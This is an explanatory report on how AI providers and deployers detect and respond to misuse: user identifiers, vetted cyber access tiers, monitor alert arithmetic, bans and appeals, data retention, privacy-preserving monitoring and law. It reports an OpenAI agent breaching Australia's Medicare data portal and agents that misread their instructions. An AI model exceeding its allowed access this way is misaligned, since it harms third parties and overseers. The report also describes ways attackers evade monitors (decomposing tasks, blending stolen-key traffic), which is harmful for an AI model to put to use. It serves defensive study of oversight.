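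Using the records involves eight tasks. The deployer and the provider both have a part in each, because the deployer controls the tools and knows its own staff, while the provider controls the model and can compare customers.

| Task | Deployer's part | Provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is in use | List its models, agents, tools and API keys | Know which customers, resellers and cloud platforms send it requests |
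| Tie activity to people | Check who its users are and send an identifier for each | Check who its customers are and connect related accounts |
| Set permissions | Limit the tools and data each user and agent can reach | Decide who gets restricted models |
| Detect and triage | Watch tool calls and access to files | Screen requests and compare accounts |
| Respond | Suspend users, revoke tool access, cancel scheduled jobs | Refuse or delay requests, suspend accounts |
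| Investigate | Find out what happened in its own systems | Trace activity across accounts |
| Notify | Tell the provider and anyone whose data it held | Tell customers, victims, authorities and other providers |
| Test | Rehearse an incident from alert to shutdown | Measure how many planted attacks the monitor catches |

### Forgotten keys

An organisation can't shut off an agent or API key it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of them. The accounting firm's list should include the assistant, its command-line tool, the key it uses to call the model and every script it has scheduled, with a named person responsible for each.

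Criminals look for forgotten keys. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in the code. An activist hacker used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. An owner can spot such use only if it knows each key's purpose and normal level of use.

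### From a request to a person

The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends allow it to suspend one person instead of a whole customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for its models with advanced hacking abilities, an entire organisation can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the requests carry no identifiers. If each user has an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, which gives deployers a selfish reason to send identifiers.

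Resellers can pass on user identifiers too. OpenRouter gives developers access to many providers' models through one API. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, when a provider requires a user identifier, OpenRouter sends a scrambled version of the one the developer supplied. If the developer supplies none, all the developer's users share one identifier, and a single user's violation can get the whole account blocked.

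Blocking an identifier works only if the deployer manages its accounts well. OpenAI tells deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and says it can't currently unblock an identifier. At the accounting firm, a block would shut out the colleague whose login was stolen, while the former employee could try another password.

Providers also check the organisations that buy access. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would have to show government photo ID and prove their connection to the organisation, which would tie each developer to one customer. But criminals can get past identity checks, so the person using a verified account may not be the person who was verified. Anthropic describes a group that stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and took over sessions in which victims had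 just passed an identity check.

### Stronger models for vetted users

Identity checks can also let a provider recognise security testers and give them help it would refuse to others. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Users need Daybreak Red for fewer refusals on Astra and for the specialised hacking models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must have a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity, which includes a government ID check. Organisations that use the API turn on access for a particular project.

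Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that run authorised break-in tests, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent at every level.

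In return, Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data, unless they already have an exemption for its most capable models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that most customers on Amazon Bedrock can't join because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme normally requires. Vetted users thus give up some privacy for more capable help, and the provider most closely monitors the accounts that could do the most damage.

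Vetting also goes wrong. OpenAI removed some users' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, even to applicants with good reasons for wanting access.

### Limits on tools

A vetted user can still give an agent too much freedom. OpenAI's approval covers access to a model, while the deployer controls the agent's tools. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI tells deployers to check each tool call against the approved scope before it runs. The application should deny unauthorised calls and pause ambiguous or risky ones for a person to approve. If nobody can review a paused call, it should not run.

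The accounting firm could have a manager approve any copy to an unlisted server instead of blocking it. This works only if requests are rare enough for the manager to read each one, because a manager who approves 40 routine requests a day may approve the theft as well.

### A hundred thousand alerts a day

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, but it also flags 99,990 harmless ones. That makes 100,890 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in 100 are correct. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the provider needs about 1,050 people working eight hours every day.

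A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts by rereading the flagged conversations with more of their context. The table shows the result if this monitor forwards 90% of the correct alerts and either 2% or 10% of the false ones.

| | One stage | Second stage passes 2% of false alerts | Second stage passes 10% of false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| False alerts | 99,990 | about 2,000 | about 10,000 |
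| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 29% | 7.5% |
| Review time per day | 8,400 hours | 234 hours | 900 hours |

At 2%, about 30 reviewers could do the work. But this figure may be optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second monitor are the ones the first flagged as harmful. If the two monitors make similar mistakes, the result would be closer to the last column, or worse.

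The second stage also discards 90 correct alerts, which lowers overall recall to 81%. The provider can recover some of these by keeping discarded alerts and reviewing them if the same account produces more. If errors are independent, an innocent user who has 20 conversations in a day has about a 0.1% chance of three or more false alerts. Errors often aren't independent, since a security tester's conversations may all look suspicious for the same reason.

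### Judging customers by their record

The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, complains in *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety* that commercial filters blocked its summaries of news about discrimination and minority groups. To reduce such false alarms, it suggests that providers compare each customer's activity with that customer's usual pattern instead of judging each answer alone. A newsroom in which 10% of answers normally break the content rules could carry on, but a sudden rise would trigger human review. A new customer would face much stricter limits until it had built up a reputation.

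The proposal comes without a test, but probability theory supports the basic idea. After an alert,

new odds of harm = old odds × recall / false-positive rate.

An alert from the monitor above multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 90. Suppose one conversation in 500 is harmful among new customers and one in 100,000 among established ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is then about 15% for a new customer and 0.09% for an established one. A provider using the 1% threshold from the earlier filter example would stop the new customer and let the established one continue.

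About 85% of the flagged conversations from new customers would still be harmless. Those customers would suffer for the misconduct of other newcomers, and if a provider blocked them often enough, they might never build a good record. Anonymous users are worse off, because each new account starts without a history. Some of them, such as dissidents or people leaving an abusive partner, have good reasons not to give their names.

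The cybersecurity programmes already place some of this burden on newcomers. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a testing firm for one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A new firm can therefore qualify by finding a vulnerability, but without a recognised credential it has to wait until its registration is a year old.

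A good record also makes an account worth stealing. GDELT's comparison with past use would help if a thief behaved very differently from the owner, but the activist hacker's traffic was mixed with the owners' traffic. A provider should therefore consider reputation when deciding how readily to act on an alert, but should still monitor everyone.

### Delay, suspend or shut down

OpenAI may begin by delaying an answer while it runs more checks, because a short delay, like a switch to a weaker model, inconveniences an innocent user only slightly. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. When the evidence is stronger, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier. For customers with zero data retention, its cybersecurity safeguards also stop individual suspicious requests.

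The provider's response may not end the incident. If OpenAI suspended the accounting firm's access at midnight, the script would still run at 2:14, because it no longer needs the model. The firm would still have to cancel the job, block the server and change the colleague's password. It could also revoke the assistant's command-line access while leaving document search available to the rest of the staff.

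A large provider bans too many accounts for people to decide each case individually. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. The count was 1.45 million in the previous six months (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the six months before that (2025 edition). The latest figure covers violations of any policy, including the rules on where people may use Claude, so it is a poor measure of how much misuse there was.

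Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher or lower than either figure, because many wrongly banned users may not appeal, and many of the appeals may come from users who broke the rules.

An appeal also helps less if the user never learns the reason for the decision. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes receiving a warning while building ordinary business software with Codex. The reply to the appeal didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved, or explain what to avoid in future. This is only one person's account. A provider has some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation could help an attacker, but a customer who doesn't know what went wrong can't correct it and may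 learn only to avoid legitimate work on logins and backups.

### How providers find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a cycle in which investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what happened and, if possible, who was responsible, and ban the accounts. They then share the findings where relevant and use them to improve the safeguards. The table shows four cases from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports.

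| Operation | First lead | Accounts closed | Information shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network in Cambodia, using ChatGPT | WhatsApp | A network, number not given | Industry partners and authorities |
| Two Chinese influence campaigns, using ChatGPT | Not given | Two clusters, number not given | The public, in a report |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, using Claude | Outside investigators | One account and its organisation | The public, in a report |
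| Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, using Claude | Not given | Number not given | Authorities, industry partners and victims |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers the Cambodian case, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the Chinese campaigns. Anthropic's September report covers the other two. Anthropic got its lead on the Russian operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

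Outside leads matter because a provider may have every message and still lack the fact that would reveal the misuse. In another of Anthropic's cases, a company ran fake dating apps in which Claude played thousands of people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details about the apps in their stores.

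These reports describe selected cases, and Anthropic says its examples aren't typical misuse, so the reports can't show what share of misuse is discovered through tips. The totals are also hard to compare because OpenAI's counts networks and Anthropic's counts accounts, and a network may contain a handful of accounts or thousands. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse.

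As in the earlier distillation campaigns, closing accounts may only move the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group.

Attackers also switch between different companies' models. Anthropic reports that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise found that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

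Companies that share information can use each other's discoveries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a report from Anthropic allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation on Claude to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Without that report, each company would have known about only part of the group's work. But a published report comes out after the investigation, and attackers can read it too, so companies also need a private way to exchange leads while accounts are still active.

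### Telling the people affected

The people harmed often have no account with the provider and can't see its records. The accounting firm's clients would depend on the firm to tell them that their files had been taken, and the firm might depend on its provider for the first warning. Early notice lets people change passwords, watch their bank accounts and preserve their own evidence.

Notification of an incident can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach was misbehaviour by an agent rather than misuse by a person. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

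A victim can lose evidence during a delay like that, even when the damage is small. If it keeps its server logs for 30 days, it would have deleted the June entries by September and would have to rely on the AI company's account of events. The same would apply if a person had used the model to break in, so notification procedures should cover both cases.

OpenAI has an alert system for agents that may have misinterpreted their instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes how it pauses or ends conversations with its Astra models in such cases. A customer can have alerts sent automatically to its own server, but must set this up separately for the API and for ChatGPT. The monitor doesn't scan every type of API request, and it can't give a detailed explanation to customers with zero data retention. Alerts go to the organisation running the agent, so if the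 agent has entered someone else's system, that organisation or OpenAI still has to tell the system's owner.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matches with known material. A match needs little interpretation, and the company already knows where to report it. But someone who discovers stolen client files in an agent's workspace has to work out whose files they are, whether the theft succeeded and whom to call. An organisation should settle as much of this as it can in advance, including who may send a warning before the investigation is complete.

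### Testing the monitor

A week with no detected attacks may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor missed every attack. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations rarely shows which. In the earlier example, the first monitor misses 100 harmful conversations and leaves about 9.9 million conversations unflagged. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the harmful ones.

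Planted attacks are more informative. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks of a certain kind has less than a 5% chance of catching 60 out of 60 in independent tests. Catching all 60 is therefore good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of similar attacks. But it is weak evidence about attacks the testers didn't think of, so they need to keep adding new kinds, including cases from other companies' threat reports.

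The test should continue after the alert. To avoid risking real client records, the accounting firm could create a folder of invented ones and have a trusted employee schedule an overnight copy to an unfamiliar server that the firm secretly controls. The firm might find that the alert arrives promptly but goes to someone who has left the company, or that the analyst on duty can suspend the account but not cancel the script.

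## What do privacy, security and law allow?

The accounting firm can test its alarms with invented clients, but its real logs would contain actual clients' incomes, debts and tax disputes. Those clients never agreed to share this with an AI company. A provider that keeps every prompt to catch a rare thief also stores the clients' confidential information, which hackers, dishonest staff and lawyers may want.

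### Why customers want nothing kept

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. Some customers can't let a provider's staff read such material, even if they trust the provider. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the companies it consulted work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. These companies also have to notify their own customers and update contracts if another company stores the data.

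Zero data retention meets these concerns because it leaves nothing to read later, but it also destroys evidence. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter can check each conversation as it happens, but nobody can compare the two if the provider has deleted the first.

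Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that a person can review them. Some of its API features, such as stored conversations and hosted agents, aren't eligible for zero retention. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several settings that a customer must change to get zero retention, and some features that always store data. If an application uses Google Maps to support its answers, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days. A developer who added maps to the accounting firm's assistant could end its zero retention without realising.

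### What providers keep

Without a special agreement, providers keep text for weeks. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives longer periods for conversations that its classifiers flag as violations. Google's *Additional usage policies* covers the Gemini API for developers, and separate rules apply to its cloud platform.

| Service | How long the provider keeps text | Main exceptions |
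|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can exclude their content |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text and 7 years for classifier scores |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Staff may read flagged content |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
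| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default |
| Google Cloud, Claude Mythos and Fable, and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Up to 30 days, for all prompts and answers | Some developers exempt approved projects |

Anthropic's longest retention periods apply to conversations already flagged as possible misuse. This helps against someone who keeps trying to get forbidden answers, but much less against decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. By the time a victim reports the attack, Anthropic may have deleted the requests that no classifier flagged.

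### Stricter rules for the strongest models

Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic predicted in its risk report, as quoted by Channel Insider, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

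In August, OpenAI announced a monitoring system that would let it keep offering zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's retention requirement, which Anthropic loosened within weeks. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum by default for every version of Mythos and Fable up to 5.2, with a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable, but not Mythos, with zero retention in their own internal applications.

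OpenAI's zero-retention offer also has limits, because its terms let it withdraw the offer for particular models and customers if it notifies those customers in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff may read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

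Google's rules for other developers' models can also override a customer's earlier choices about prompt storage, according to its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. OpenAI can approve zero retention for its flagship models on Google Cloud, but an approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't apply there.

Models with strong hacking or scientific abilities have stricter retention rules, but the rules generally depend on which model is used, rather than what the user asks. A lawyer who asks Fable to summarise a contract is subject to the same 30-day default as someone who asks it about viruses.

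### Logs as a target

A log stores secrets from many places together. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text.

Agent traces need particular care because tool results can include files that contain passwords. An investigator usually needs to know that an agent opened such a file, but rarely needs the passwords. The logging software should therefore remove them before it saves the trace.

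Dishonest staff are another danger. If the accounting firm's traces contained the full text of every document its assistant had read, anyone who could search the traces could read many of the client files without opening the client folder. A former employee with an investigator's password could get the files this way, without using a script to copy them.

Encryption protects data only if a thief can't get the key. Some cloud services let customers hold the key to their stored data, so they can make the data unreadable by withdrawing it. Google does not apply such keys to its abuse-monitoring logs, so its customers can't make those logs unreadable this way.

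Deleting logs sooner limits how much a thief can take at once. If a firm sends 1,000 prompts a day, a thief who copies the whole log gets 30,000 prompts when they are kept for 30 days, 55,000 when kept for 55 days, and about 180,000 when kept for six months.

### When a court wants the log

A court order also overrides a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging copyright infringement. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the logs might contain evidence for the newspapers suing it. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves.

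OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep saving new data ended on September 26, 2025. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI had no stored prompts from those API customers to preserve.

In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld that order too, in January 2026. The users weren't parties to the copyright lawsuit, and most had presumably never thought their chats could become evidence in one.

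A provider that keeps logs to fight misuse can't guarantee that they will be used only for that purpose. Neither can a deployer, so the accounting firm should expect that a client's opponent in a lawsuit might ask for the assistant's traces.

### Ways to record less

Providers and deployers can reduce these risks without giving up monitoring, but every method loses something.

| Method | Can it link requests over time? | What it gives up |
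|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Yes, if each person keeps the same code | Details that may be the best clue |
| Short retention | Only within the retention period | Slow attacks and late discoveries |
| Metadata only | Yes, by account, time and network address | What the user asked for |
| Aggregate analysis | By topic, and by person only if staff can trace a group to its accounts | Attackers who act alone |
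| Automated review of customer-held logs | Yes, within one customer | The provider's own access to the evidence |
| Protected hardware | Yes, if it can read an encrypted history | Easy appeals, repairs and updates |

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details. If the software always replaces an employee's name with the same code, a monitor can still follow that employee across sessions. But removing every network address from the accounting firm's logs would also remove the address of the thief's server, which is the best evidence against him.

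The effect of short retention depends on the attacker's pace. An attacker might ask for five parts of a hacking tool, one every ten days. With a 30-day limit, the provider has deleted the first part by the time the fifth request arrives. With a seven-day limit, it never has more than one part at a time.

One way around this is to delete the text and keep a conclusion about it. Isak and Dressman's detector needs only a checklist of the components that each user has obtained, so it could keep adding to the list after the conversations were deleted. But nobody could then check a disputed entry against the original text.

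Metadata alone would have shown how fast the espionage group was sending requests to Claude Code. It wouldn't distinguish the accounting firm's backup from the theft if each involved one ordinary request from the same account. Metadata can also be quite revealing, for instance if it shows an employee starting to use a divorce lawyer's chatbot at two in the morning.

Google's monitoring of Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) includes "anonymized shingles". A shingle is generally a short run of consecutive words, and two texts that share many shingles are probably near-copies. For example, "Copy every file in the client folder" contains five three-word shingles, and replacing "client" with "payroll" leaves three of them unchanged. The two sentences contain seven different shingles in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or 43%. Comparing shingles can link repeated jailbreaks, but it misses requests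 that express the same idea in different words.

### Looking at groups instead of people

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff see the descriptions that pass, such as "help with tax returns".

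Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network. To do that, someone had to trace the activity back to individual accounts, which the privacy protections in ordinary use are meant to prevent. Since February 2025, Anthropic has also used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work.

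Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out personal details, and it has no mathematical guarantee. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a system with a guarantee based on differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy means that adding one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy.

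The same guarantee limits how well such a system can catch one person. Suppose it raises an alarm with probability q when the attacker's data is absent. With his data included,

P(alarm) ≤ e^ε × q.

If ε is 1 and q is 1%, the chance of an alarm rises to at most 2.7%. An analyst could raise q, but would then get more false alarms. Differential privacy therefore suits a provider that wants to know whether fraud is increasing, but not one that needs to find a single fraudster. A campaign with thousands of accounts can still show up, because the guarantee weakens as more people's data changes.

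### Monitoring that staff cannot read

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to detect individual misuse without showing the text to anyone at OpenAI. Under zero retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together and reports only the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text to appeal.

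Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can also store logs in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Its software scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in autumn 2026.

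This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, because the customer also wants to catch them. It should work less well when the customer is the attacker, because the warning would go to the attacker. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers in the temporary zero-retention arrangement, but its announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn from a flag in the new system.

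Neither announcement explains how the software would combine evidence from different customers' storage. If three organisations each receive one part of a hacking tool, a short signal about type and severity is unlikely to show that the parts fit together. A malicious customer might also delete entries from storage it controls, so the log would have to be tamper-evident.

Protected hardware could replace some of this trust with technical checks. In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Through remote attestation, the processor sends a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A customer could check that statement before releasing the key that decrypts its logs. The program could then search months of those logs without revealing them to the provider's staff.

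In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such tools offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the customer has approved one particular program. When the provider changes the monitor to recognise a new jailbreak, the customer has to approve the new program or trust somebody else to do so. Until then, the old monitor may keep missing the jailbreak.

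### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but that duty doesn't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include certain tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components in some regulated products.

Providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both rules apply unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

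These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

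Even when the rules apply, the required logs may not contain what a misuse investigator needs. *Article 12 Record-keeping* says the logs are for identifying risks from the system and major changes to it, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It doesn't generally require logging full prompts. The accounting firm's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk if it only searches documents and writes scripts.

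Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, and the EU has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers must keep a record of each incident to comply, but they don't have to record every conversation.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, companies need a legal basis to process personal data, may collect only what their purpose requires, and may not keep it longer than necessary. The law recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so it doesn't forbid monitoring for misuse. It sets no fixed retention period, so a provider that keeps data for 30 or 55 days has to be able to justify that choice.

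The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people. If an automated flag could make someone lose an important service, a person may need to review the decision, and the reviewer may need to read the conversation. This is in tension with the new monitoring systems, which protect privacy by keeping the provider's staff away from the text.

California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents since January 1, 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is about catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so developers wouldn't have to report the theft of a client folder. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

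Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI incident records. Federal law does require online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it and to preserve the reported content for a year, so even zero retention has an exception for this material.

### Mass monitoring and narrow access

The civil-liberties objection is that monitoring everyone treats millions of innocent people as suspects. People may stop asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a banned political party if they think someone is reading. Once the records exist, governments and companies will find new uses for them. During the copyright case, a ChatGPT user argued that the preservation order could amount to nationwide mass surveillance. Wang rejected the argument because the order only required a private company to keep certain data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit.

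By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations the company keeps under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Anthropic records every access in a tamper-proof log, and eligible customers can get their own record of who looked.

Such controls greatly reduce the number of users whose conversations human reviewers read. In the earlier example of a provider with two effective stages of automated review, reviewers would read about 2,000 harmless conversations a day, or 0.02% of the traffic. That still adds up to roughly 730,000 a year.

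Narrow access doesn't fully answer the objection, because software still examines everybody's conversations, and people may censor themselves even if they know a human will probably never look. It also doesn't bind a court, or a company that later changes its terms. Anthropic changed its retention rules twice in three months, and its temporary exception allows it to withdraw zero retention again.

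An audit also has to check whether reviewers' access was justified. An access log can show that an approved reviewer opened a flagged conversation, but not that the flag was reasonable or that the reviewer needed to read all of it. An outside auditor could check a random sample of these decisions, but would have to read some of the conversations to do so.
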